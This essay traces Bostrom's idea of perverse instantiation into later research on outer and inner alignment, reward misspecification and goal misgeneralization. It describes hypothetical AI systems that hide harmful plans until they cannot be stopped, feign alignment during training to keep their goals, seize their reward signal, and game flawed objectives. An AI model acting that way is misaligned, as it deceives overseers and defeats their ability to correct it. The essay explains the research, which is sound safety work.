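# Perverse instantiation, outer alignment and reward misspecification

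## What Bostrom meant by perverse instantiation in 2014

Perverse instantiation is a failure in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system satisfies its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on what could follow if machines came to far exceed human intelligence. The idea is much older. The notes in *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, mention genies, King Midas and a 1947 story about robots, *With Folded Hands*. Researchers have since sorted such failures by cause, for instance as failures of outer or inner alignment, and developers now train most AI systems instead of programming their goals by hand. How much of Bostrom's category still applies depends on what he assumed.

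### Three malignant failures

Chapter 8 of the book covers "malignant" failures, which cause existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what the future could have held. Many AI projects fail benignly, for example by running out of money. A malignant failure leaves no chance to try again, so Bostrom remarks that there can be at most one. Only a project that got most things right could build a machine powerful enough to fail in this way.

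Perverse instantiation comes first on his list. He defines it as a superintelligence finding a way to meet its final goal, as specified, that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. In infrastructure profusion, an agent converts large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing some goal and ruins humanity's prospects as a side effect. In mind crime, the victims are simulated minds with moral status, which the AI creates inside itself for its own purposes and may mistreat or delete. Bostrom's paperclip example, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, can be both infrastructure profusion and perverse instantiation. It is infrastructure profusion because the AI's factories spread over the Earth, and perverse instantiation because they produce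 a glut of paperclips, which its makers did ask for.

### From smiles to electrodes

Bostrom explains the idea through a series of example goals, starting with "Make us smile." A person given this goal would tell jokes, but the AI paralyzes human facial muscles into a permanent smile. It compares methods only by how fully they achieve the goal, and paralysis achieves it more fully than jokes do. In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher attributes the programmers' oversight to human biases and filters. Paralysis is so far from what people expect that they never consider it, while a machine without those filters may treat it as just an efficient option.

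The programmers then change the goal to making us smile "without directly interfering with our facial muscles". The AI instead produces the same smiles by stimulating the part of the motor cortex that controls those muscles. The new clause rules out one method, but the goal is still visible smiles, so the AI will prefer any remaining way of producing them in bulk to telling jokes.

Bostrom's next example is the goal "Make us happy", which names happiness itself rather than an outward sign of it. He grants for the sake of argument that someone could define happiness in computer code, which is a large concession. The AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of our brains. The goal no longer relies on a crude proxy, but it gives no weight to the friends, work and some contact with reality that people who want to be happy usually also want. Bostrom suggests that if pleasure is the measure,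 the AI could go further and copy human minds into computers, record one minute of drugged ecstasy and replay it endlessly, provided that the copies counted as "us".

If an AI has a conscience and its goal is to avoid the pangs of guilt, it can achieve that goal by removing the module that produces them.

These examples illustrate perverse instantiation but don't prove that every goal has one. The general claim rests on the AI searching better than its programmers do, which makes their failure to find a flaw in a goal weak evidence that it has none. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought that one broad clause could replace all the patching. Programmers would ask for ten paperclips and add that the AI must not kill anyone or otherwise disturb the world. The commenter argued that a machine unable to understand that clause could not understand "make 10 paperclips" either. Bostrom had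 considered a still broader clause in chapter 13, the instruction "Do What I Mean". He objected that nobody knew how to put it into code, and that anyone who could do so in a general form would not need the rest of the goal.

### Wireheading

Bostrom's last example is a goal that needs no definition of happiness and that a programmer in 2014 could easily have written down: "Maximize the time-discounted integral of your future reward signal." The reward signal is a number that the AI receives from moment to moment, and the AI's goal is to make the total as large as possible, with later reward counting for less. The idea is that a trainer rewards good behavior, so an AI that seeks reward will behave well.

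Chapter 12 of the book contains a formula for an ideal agent of this sort. Leaving the discount aside, at step *k* of a life that ends at step *m*, the agent picks the action that maximizes the expected value of

r(k) + r(k+1) + … + r(m)

where each *r* is the reward at one step. The trainer's wishes appear nowhere in the sum. They matter to the agent only for as long as the trainer controls the reward. A weak agent cannot get at the signal, so the arrangement holds. A strong one can short-circuit the reward pathway and clamp the signal at its maximum, which beats anything it could earn by pleasing a trainer. Bostrom calls this wireheading. He doubts that the AI would then sit in a harmless stupor, because it would still have reason to gather resources and remove threats in order to protect the reward to come.

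### "This is not what we meant"

Bostrom accepts that an AI clever enough to rewire a brain would also know that nobody wanted it to. The AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", he writes, but the programmers made human happiness its final goal, and doing what they had in mind is no part of that goal. Their intention therefore has only instrumental value to the AI, insofar as knowing it helps achieve that goal. Nate Soares makes the same point about programming in *The Value Learning Problem*: a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and the program may poorly match what its programmers intended.

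An AI that knows what people meant could use that knowledge to hide a plan they would reject. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by giving useful answers, showing a delightful personality and making money. It gets better at pleasing the sponsor as its abilities grow, until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If it is still too weak to get away with this, it may hide the idea, stay charming until nobody can stop it, and then implant the electrodes. Bostrom calls this reversal a treacherous turn. A good record in testing therefore gives the sponsor little assurance, because an AI with the intended goal and one with the literal goal would behave alike while weak.

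### Four assumptions

Bostrom's catastrophic cases combine four assumptions, which can come apart:

- (a) The AI has a final goal, and its programmers fixed it.
- (b) It searches powerfully for ways to satisfy that goal, and so finds options that people never considered.
- (c) It is indifferent to what the programmers meant, except where their meaning is useful to it.
- (d) It has, or can gain, enough power to make the failure irreversible.

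Of these, (b) had the clearest experimental support at the time, from systems far short of superintelligence. Chapter 10 describes evolutionary algorithms, programs that vary candidate designs and keep the ones that score best. Researchers used one to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, but gave it no capacitor, a part engineers would normally think indispensable. The winning circuit looked as if it should not work, but it had turned its circuit-board tracks into an aerial and was amplifying signals from nearby personal computers. In another experiment, biologists bred flour beetles for small populations. They got the lower fertility and slower development one might expect, but also more cannibalism. In both cases, selection alone met the experimenters' criterion in a way nobody had foreseen, without an agent that held the criterion as its final goal and read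 it too literally.

Assumption (d) turns such an oddity into a catastrophe. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of the book, objected that Bostrom treats great intelligence as virtual omnipotence. Davis argued that builders could install a device inside the machine, out of its reach, that cuts the power on a signal. The sponsor case partly answers this, since an AI that conceals its plan gives nobody a reason to send the signal. But it does not show that a very intelligent machine would overpower everyone once it stopped hiding its plan.

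### Goals that nobody writes by hand

Assumption (a) is the easiest to caricature. Chapter 12, "Acquiring values", rules out the impression that chapter 8 can give on its own, that Bostrom expected programmers to type in a sentence and switch the machine on. It covers what he calls the value-loading problem, which is how to get a value into an artificial agent so that the agent pursues it as a final goal. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so programmers would have to define it in terms that ultimately reduce to mathematical operators and memory addresses. Bostrom judges that writing out the complete goal looks "hopelessly out of reach" for any plausible human value. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, shows that even paperclips are hard to define, since it is unclear whether to count staples, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use. On his reading,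 Bostrom's proposals for giving a machine complex human values are all ways of having it learn them.

Bostrom considers several ways to give an AI the right values. One is to evolve a mind that has them, but the search might find a design that passes the formal test while violating the unstated expectations behind it, as the oscillator did. He is no more optimistic about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, because of wireheading. He argues that such a system gets better at estimating which states and actions lead to reward, but its final goal, so far as it has one, is still to maximize future reward.

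A less noticed passage concerns value accretion, the gradual acquisition of values through experience, which is roughly how Bostrom thinks people acquire theirs. He warns in a summary table that if programmers copy the human mechanism badly, the AI may generalize from its experience differently from people and end up with "unintended final goals". In this case the programmers build the mechanism, but no one writes the resulting goal. This one-line warning is the closest the book comes to how later researchers would pose the problem.

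He gives much more room to value learning. The programmers supply a criterion that picks out the right values, and the AI works out which values meet it. He compares this to an agent whose goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. It has not read the letter, but it can guess that the text is likelier to ask for less suffering than for plastic bags over every lake. The formal version starts from an ordinary utility maximizer, which picks the action *y* with the highest value of

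Σ_w P(w | E, y) · U(w)

Here *w* runs over possible worlds, *E* is the agent's evidence, *P* is a probability and *U* is a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each world. The value learner does not know *U*, so it averages over the candidates:

Σ_w P(w | E, y) · Σ_U U(w) · P(V(U) | w)

The new term is the probability that a candidate *U* satisfies the criterion *V*, if *w* is the actual world. In value learning, the AI still has a definite final goal, and new evidence changes only its beliefs about what that goal is. Programmers must still specify *V*, which is now the difficult part. If *V* refers to a physical letter without specifying a time, the AI might overwrite the letter with a goal that is easier to achieve. It might also interpret a good letter in a way the writers did not intend. Bostrom describes that misinterpretation as a risk of perverse instantiation, so he did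 not limit the problem to goals written by hand.

### Davis's objection

Davis thought that Bostrom had the difficulty backwards. In chapter 12, Bostrom illustrates the hidden complexity of human values by comparing them with vision, which feels effortless but takes enormous computation. Davis replied that computer vision is a central problem of AI and that Bostrom assumes researchers will solve it, so he asked why they could not solve ethics too. An AI able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what they consider moral, and Davis could not see what technical obstacle would then remain to making it comply. As a minimal test, he proposed choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI cannot manipulate their preferences, and instructing the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

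Bostrom's book already contains a reply to Davis. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to understand human intentions easily, but thinks it will be hard to make it pursue them. He adds that, for safety, the AI should have this motivation before it can resist a change of goals, which may be before it can fully represent the concepts involved. Davis skips this step when he writes "instruct", since an instruction guides only a machine that already has the goal of following instructions as people mean them. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 20*, a 2015 post from the same reading group, one reader raised a more concrete problem: if the test identifies the dead by the books about them, the AI could rewrite the books. Another reader answered that a careful design could tie the goal to the people themselves.

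The reply holds against the claim that understanding is sufficient, but it is weaker on timing. Bostrom does not show that a system couldn't acquire a rich understanding of human morality before it had any settled goal. If it could, programmers could draw on that understanding when they set the goal. In his IEET commentary, Danaher reports a related objection from Richard Loosemore, who argued that the whole worry about literal-minded machines assumes a style of AI that developers need not adopt.

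### Writing a goal and training with a reward

Suppose a developer wants a machine that makes people smile. Bostrom's chapter 8 examples suggest that she would write a function that takes a description of the world and returns the number of smiles in it. Another part of the program would propose plans, predict the outcome of each, and use the function to choose among them. The goal is in a known place, so she can inspect it there and edit it to change what the machine pursues.

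To train a machine instead, she starts with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers. She also writes a reward function, a rule that scores behavior, for example by giving one point whenever a camera detects a smile. The network acts, the reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make high-scoring actions more likely. This cycle repeats, perhaps millions of times. The network need not contain the reward function or any statement of it. The scores shape it from outside, much as the biologists' choices shaped the beetles. After training, she can delete the reward function and the network will go on acting as it did.

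She now has two separate worries, where the handwritten program gave her one. The first is that the reward function may score the wrong thing. Petersen imagines a machine that earns reward when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips, and that learns to point the camera at photographs of paperclips. The second is that the reward function may be fine, but training may still produce a network with some other aim that happened to score well. If jokes were the only way to get a smile during training, a network that aims to tell jokes would have earned the same points as one that aims to get smiles by any means, and she cannot tell from the code which one she has built.

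## How the idea became an outer alignment problem, 2015 to 2020

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers gave several names to the problem of an objective that scores the wrong thing, the last of which was "outer alignment". Bostrom had asked what a superintelligence would do with its goal, while these later terms mostly refer to the step at which a system's builders went wrong.

### Edges and extremes

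Some of the earliest names came from Arbital, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others wrote encyclopedia-style articles on AI alignment. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who gives an AI a goal U, expecting some pleasant option X to score highest on it. But another option, X′, which the programmer never imagined, scores higher and is not so pleasant. *Edge instantiation*, which Yudkowsky last edited in March 2016, covers the narrower case where the best-scoring option lies at the edge of what is possible. The article classifies edge instantiation as a special case of unforeseen maximum, and unforeseen maximum as a special case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation.

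Its main example begins with the same goal as Bostrom's, making people smile. Bill Hibbard had suggested that an AI could learn this goal from pictures of smiling humans. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces. The faces would be that small because more of them would fit. A maximizer would choose this strange option because it scores best. Ambiguity alone would produce such a result less reliably, since an AI that picked at random among all the things that count as smiles might pick an ordinary one.

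Yudkowsky then considers some patches for an agent whose task is to fill a cauldron. The agent floods the workshop, because more water scores higher. The programmer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other agents to carry the water. The programmer next caps the score at 1 for four buckets or more and 0 for anything less. Adding four buckets might give the agent a 99.9% chance of scoring 1, but a fleet of backup agents might raise that to 99.99%, so it still builds the fleet. Yudkowsky offered this as a hypothesis about advanced agents, without experiments.

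Arbital applied the problem to learned goals as well as those written by hand. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, a large, complicated utility function that the AI has learned may have its maximum somewhere nobody foresaw, especially once the AI becomes more capable.

*Edge instantiation* relies on an observation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. The remark fits his wider argument, summarized in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017), that the danger is a machine that makes very good decisions according to a utility function that may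 not match human values.

The word "often" matters here. If the color of a factory's walls has no effect on its output, a paperclip maximizer has no reason to repaint them. It does have a reason to take over farmland, because farmland and factories compete for space. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* makes a related reservation, that Russell's claim is not obviously true in general but probably holds when the system maximizes or minimizes some of its *k* variables. The same post extends the worry to modest targets. Suppose an agent's score is −(v − 15)², so that it wants some variable *v* to equal 15. The expected score is

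−(mean of v − 15)² − (variance of v)

Even when *v* already averages 15, the agent can gain by making it vary less, for example by taking control of whatever disturbs it. The backup agents around the cauldron serve the same purpose.

### When a partial objective must fail

At the end of 2020, two researchers at Berkeley presented a theorem specifying when leaving something out of an objective is bound to do damage. In a made-up example, someone has 100 units of effort to split between *x*, which she can measure, and *y*, which she can't. The true value of a split is √x + √y, but she tells a machine to maximize √x.

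| Split (x, y) | Proxy, √x | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 80) | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| (50, 50) | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| (80, 20) | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| (100, 0) | 10 | 10 |

At first the machine helps, because too little effort was going into *x*. After the even split, every further gain on the proxy makes the overall result worse for her, and beyond (80, 20) she is worse off than if she had left the machine off. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect the turning point.

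*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with *L* attributes that a person cares about. Her utility *U* rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states *s* are possible, and since *C* also rises with each attribute, the attributes can't all keep increasing. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy for *U* that depends on only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*), and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value.

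Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the room this creates to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. In the illustration, *y* ends at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be bad. If the true value were 3x + y, for example, putting everything into *x* would be right.

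The second theorem is about unlimited loss, and it needs two conditions. One is that, for every utility level *u*, the set of states that are possible and at least that good,

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than *u*. The other is that the floor of at least one missing attribute is low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing the proxy eventually drives utility down to any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The compactness condition is also necessary: without it, some proxies escape the guarantee. The illustration does not reach this result, because *y* stops at zero and the true value never drops below 10.

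When the first condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. In the paper, an attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of the constraint used up, (∂U/∂s)/(∂C/∂s). If every attribute's sensitivity shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows, then, with some technical assumptions, the set is compact. In the paper's example, a content recommender serves ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. Overall utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly, and using other pairs of attributes in the proxy does no better in the end.

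The paper also describes two solutions. The robot can hold the missing attributes fixed, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, but someone then has to specify how to avoid changing a large and partly unknown set of things. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly relative to how fast she reacts, and does not interfere with her revisions. An AI that hides its plans, like the one in Bostrom's treacherous turn, would violate the last condition.

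The theorem applies to a system that pursues its objective without limit. It does not establish when the loss would occur, and a partial objective may be useful for a long time before the turning point. It also does not establish whether a trained network would pursue its objective that far.

### Cleaning robots and racing boats

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) extended the problem to ordinary machine learning. They cited Bostrom's book for the risk of misspecified objectives in superintelligent agents, but set such scenarios aside because they thought these could lead to imprecise speculation. They focused instead on accidents, which they sorted by where in the development process something went wrong.

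Amodei and colleagues use the running example of a robot that cleans an office. If its reward covers only cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that route is quicker, which they call a negative side effect. The vase is one of Russell's unconstrained variables, because the objective leaves it out and so gives it no value. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes, and if it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it may make new ones. They call this reward hacking, in which an easy solution formally maximizes the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They also count wireheading as reward hacking, along with the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals, an example Bostrom had also used.

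"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" attributes side effects and reward hacking to a wrong objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". It puts failures under a correct objective in a separate group, such as when a robot that learned to clean in offices uses the same strategies on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. This grouping partly anticipates the later division between outer and inner alignment.

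Amodei and colleagues argued that designers' blunders in choosing rewards have general causes. One is that a robot sees only part of the office it cleans, so designers have to reward what it perceives. Another is that designers may pick a measure that correlates with success only until they reward it. A robot's use of bleach might track how much it cleans, for example, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

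In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, gathered cases of this kind into a master list under the name "specification gaming". Her post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, uses the term for solutions that meet an objective as written but leave the designer's real problem unsolved. The term covers evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning, but she reserved it for clear hacks and excluded solutions that are merely poor.

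In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) counted around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In a boat-racing game, the designers gave extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went in circles hitting the same blocks without finishing the race. Learning the reward from human judgments did not remove the problem. A simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person scoring it.

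Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification in such cases, not the learning algorithm, which worked as it should. They add that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so specifications need to improve as algorithms do. They also admit that no objective test separates a loophole from a brilliant idea. The difference depends on what the designers intended, as in Bostrom's definition. The Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move in its second game against Lee Sedol, and people admired it because winning was the goal.

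DeepMind researchers had also named the different objectives involved. As Vika announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), the company's safety team opened its blog with a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, who distinguished three specifications. The ideal specification is what the designers want, and the design specification is what they actually use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective that best describes what the system then does. For the boat, the ideal is to finish the race quickly, but the design and revealed specifications both favor hitting green blocks, so the mistake lies between the ideal and the design. If the designers had rewarded only finishing and the boat had still gone in circles, the mistake would lie between the design and the behavior.

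### Two gaps

A revealed specification describes a system by its behavior. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what internal process might produce that behavior. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through options for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer by this definition, because its designer did the searching.

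In machine learning, the training algorithm is an optimizer. It searches for a network that does well on the base objective, meaning the loss or reward that the developers chose. The network it finds may be a set of habits that work, or it may itself search through plans. In the latter case the authors call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta", and whatever it searches for is its mesa-objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective. In their notation,

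θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and π_θ for the behavior they produce. Training picks the θ whose behavior does best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that choice only through the behavior, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same actions do equally well in training.

The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

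"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the inner gap with a maze. An agent gets 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to a door or, just as skillfully, to a red object, even though the reward was correct throughout.

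Why would training produce a network that searches at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose training has *P* units of effort to spend on *N* kinds of situation, each needing its own behavior. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does *x* units of searching for itself, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

When a network must handle many situations, training can tune it only a little for each one, but the network can run its own search in full each time. Varied tasks should therefore favor mesa-optimizers, which are networks that do this kind of search. "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that this theoretical model makes questionable assumptions. The paper gives no example of a dangerous mesa-optimizer and states that the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce any.

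"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) describes a cleaning robot that optimizes the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Given the chance, it scatters the dust again so that it can sweep some more. The robot in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper behaves in almost the same way, making messes in order to clean them. The two failures have different causes, which an observer could not identify from the behavior alone. In the 2016 example the designers rewarded the wrong thing, while in the 2019 example they rewarded clean floors and the robot learned to maximize the number of sweeps.

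The paper's most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer scores well because it expects that training would change it if it didn't. Suppose an agent wants to reach corner B of a grid as often as possible, but the reward is for reaching corner A. It will make five runs, of which only the first two are training. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B three times. To behave this way, the agent must care about what happens after the next adjustment, know roughly what training rewards, and expect training to end. The paper cites Bostrom only once, in this discussion, for the treacherous turn.

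They also claim that a mesa-optimizer may take extreme actions, well outside what its programmers intended, to maximize its own objective. The extreme optimization that Bostrom feared in perverse instantiation can thus serve a goal that no one specified. But they add that a network that is not an optimizer may be safe even when its base objective is imperfect, because it might not push that objective past the point where doing so leads to good outcomes.

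This second claim is rightly cautious, because training is also a form of optimization and can find the loophole. The evolved circuit did no searching of its own, and the boat could go in circles just by repeating learned behavior. A network that does no search of its own is less likely to produce a new extreme solution after training, but it can still carry out one that training has already found.

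### Perfect training as a test

By 2020 people were using "inner" and "outer" in conflicting ways, and Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, published revised definitions. He proposed that an objective function is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing the goal its behavior reveals would not lead to actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

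In 2019, outer alignment meant a match between an objective and an intention. The 2020 version is a thought experiment, much like the one in Amodei and colleagues, in which one imagines that training worked perfectly and asks whether the result would be acceptable. A perfectly trained maze agent would go to doors of every color, so its reward passes the test, at least for mazes. The boat's reward fails because perfect training would make the boat hit green blocks even more efficiently. By this test, Hubinger classed training a model to maximize paperclips as an outer alignment problem, because that objective is not aligned even with infinite data.

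He also narrowed inner alignment to mesa-optimizers, and used the broader term "objective robustness" for any network whose behavior reveals the wrong goal under a good reward. By "infinite data" he meant that the model gives the best answer to every input it receives, both in training and in use. He conceded that this becomes awkward for a system acting in the world, where the original reward function may not be well defined. For instance, a reward that counts smiles on a laboratory camera may assign no score to most of what a powerful machine could do elsewhere. He thought outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases.

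### How much of this was Bostrom's

Among these texts, only *Edge instantiation* explicitly classes its own term as a kind of perverse instantiation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Bostrom among the researchers who warned that better optimization of badly specified objectives would amplify harm. Krakovna and colleagues retell the story of King Midas without mentioning Bostrom. Hubinger and colleagues call outer alignment "the traditional problem" but do not trace it to Bostrom's book, and Hubinger's ruling on the paperclip maximizer borrows the example without discussing perverse instantiation. Later readers therefore inferred that perverse instantiation and outer misalignment are the same, which is a fair inference for the paperclip maximizer because its makers asked for paperclips.

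Perverse instantiation and outer alignment failure both involve a flawed objective and something that optimizes it hard. An outer alignment failure need not be catastrophic, since a toy boat going in circles counts as one. Most known cases are on that scale, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the behavior of agents that exploit flawed rewards as typically benign. Outer alignment failure also doesn't require the system itself to hold the goal, so the network that steers the boat need not represent points or races. Bostrom's AI understands what people meant but has no motive to act on it, whereas the boat's network may have no understanding of what people meant.

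In another respect, the new category is narrower than the old examples suggest. It excludes the robot that scatters dust in order to sweep it up again, even though that robot, much like the AI with the electrodes, satisfies its own goal exactly and ruins what people wanted. The robot's programmers rewarded clean floors, and nobody gave it a goal based on the number of sweeps. Bostrom's definition of perverse instantiation requires a goal that the programmers defined, so the robot does not qualify, and by Hubinger's definition it is not a failure of outer alignment either.

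## Wrong rewards and wrongly learned goals, 2021 to 2023

When Hubinger and colleagues separated outer from inner alignment in 2019, researchers had dozens of anecdotes about systems that exploited a badly chosen reward, but no systematic study of when this happens. They had little more than thought experiments, such as the maze with red doors, about systems that learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Within three years, researchers had run experiments on both problems, which they now called reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization.

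### The car on the ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage when their reward is wrong. For each task they wrote a "true" reward, representing what a designer wants, and a proxy that the designer might plausibly use instead. They trained agents on the proxy alone and then scored them on the true reward. Their nine proxies covered four simulations: road traffic, the Atari game Riverraid, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and COVID restrictions in a population modeled on Austin, Texas. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and some measured only part of the road network.

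In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp, among simulated human drivers. The designer wants a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slows the highway a little. Agents with large networks stop their cars on the ramp. Drivers already on the highway greatly outnumber the stopped cars and no longer have to brake, so the average speed rises, but the average commute gets much longer because the people on the ramp are stuck.

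Across the tasks, Pan and colleagues enlarged the networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell abruptly, at a size where the agent switched to a different kind of behavior. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted these abrupt drops. The small networks had not found the new behavior, whereas the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn hides its plan. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector they tried did little better than guessing on at least one task.

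The agents exploited the difference between proxy and true reward although the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks, even for fully trained agents. Longer training could have the same effect as a larger network. In Riverraid, with a proxy that penalized jerky movement too little, the true reward at first rose with the proxy and then fell, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory would suggest.

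Some of these failures depend on what one accepts as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded. Pan and colleagues counted them as worse because they used more insulin, and the chosen true reward reflected the needs of a patient who has to keep costs down. A richer patient might prefer the larger networks. Not every flawed proxy was harmful, either. Agents rewarded for surviving Riverraid with as little shooting as possible also got better at the ordinary game, since surviving longer earned points, although a few found a bug that held the plane motionless at the start.

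### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of wrongly learned goals. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

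The reward was correct throughout. In training, getting the coin and going right earned the same points, and going right was apparently easier to learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that came to go for the moved coin by continuing to learn in the new levels, without any information about rewards there.

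A goal of reaching the end wall would explain the original agent's behavior just as well as a goal of going right, so the researchers made the wall permeable to test which it had learned. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the system also contained a critic, a part that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, which makes it hard to speak of a single goal that training produced.

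Langosco and colleagues also needed to separate an agent with the wrong goal from one that has merely stopped working. Their definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

In the upper line, the agent pursues some reward function *R*, and in the lower one it is a "device" that follows some fixed rule *d* for reacting to what it sees. The weights η give the prior plausibility of each *R* or *d*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new situation and p_agent is still larger than p_device on average. They tested this on artificial paths in a small grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that headed for the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical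 for anything much larger than a grid.

Langosco and colleagues had designed their levels to produce the failure, but Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, report a case that nobody designed. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order often went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then swapped in an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe the penalties it received. When they instead turned its view of the world upside down, it got stuck near one spot and lost little reward. A competent agent with the wrong goal can therefore do more harm than a broken one.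 Shah and colleagues add that they deliberately constructed most of their other examples, which therefore provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

### One outcome, two causes

Bostrom's first example, the AI that paralyzes people's faces into a smile, can result from either a wrong reward or a wrongly learned goal. In case A, a developer rewards an AI for each smile that a camera detects. Some people in training grin without being happy, and those grins earn points too. The AI learns to value smiles. In case B, the developer hires raters who reward only real contentment and are never fooled. But the contented people in training always smile, and nobody else does, so this AI also learns to value smiles.

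| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| What earned reward | Smiles | Contentment |
| What the AI values | Smiles | Smiles |
| What it does with enough power | Paralyzes faces | Paralyzes faces |
| Score of that act on the original reward | High | Low |
| Name of the failure | Reward misspecification | Goal misgeneralization |
| Remedy | Stop rewarding fake smiles | Include contented people who don't smile |

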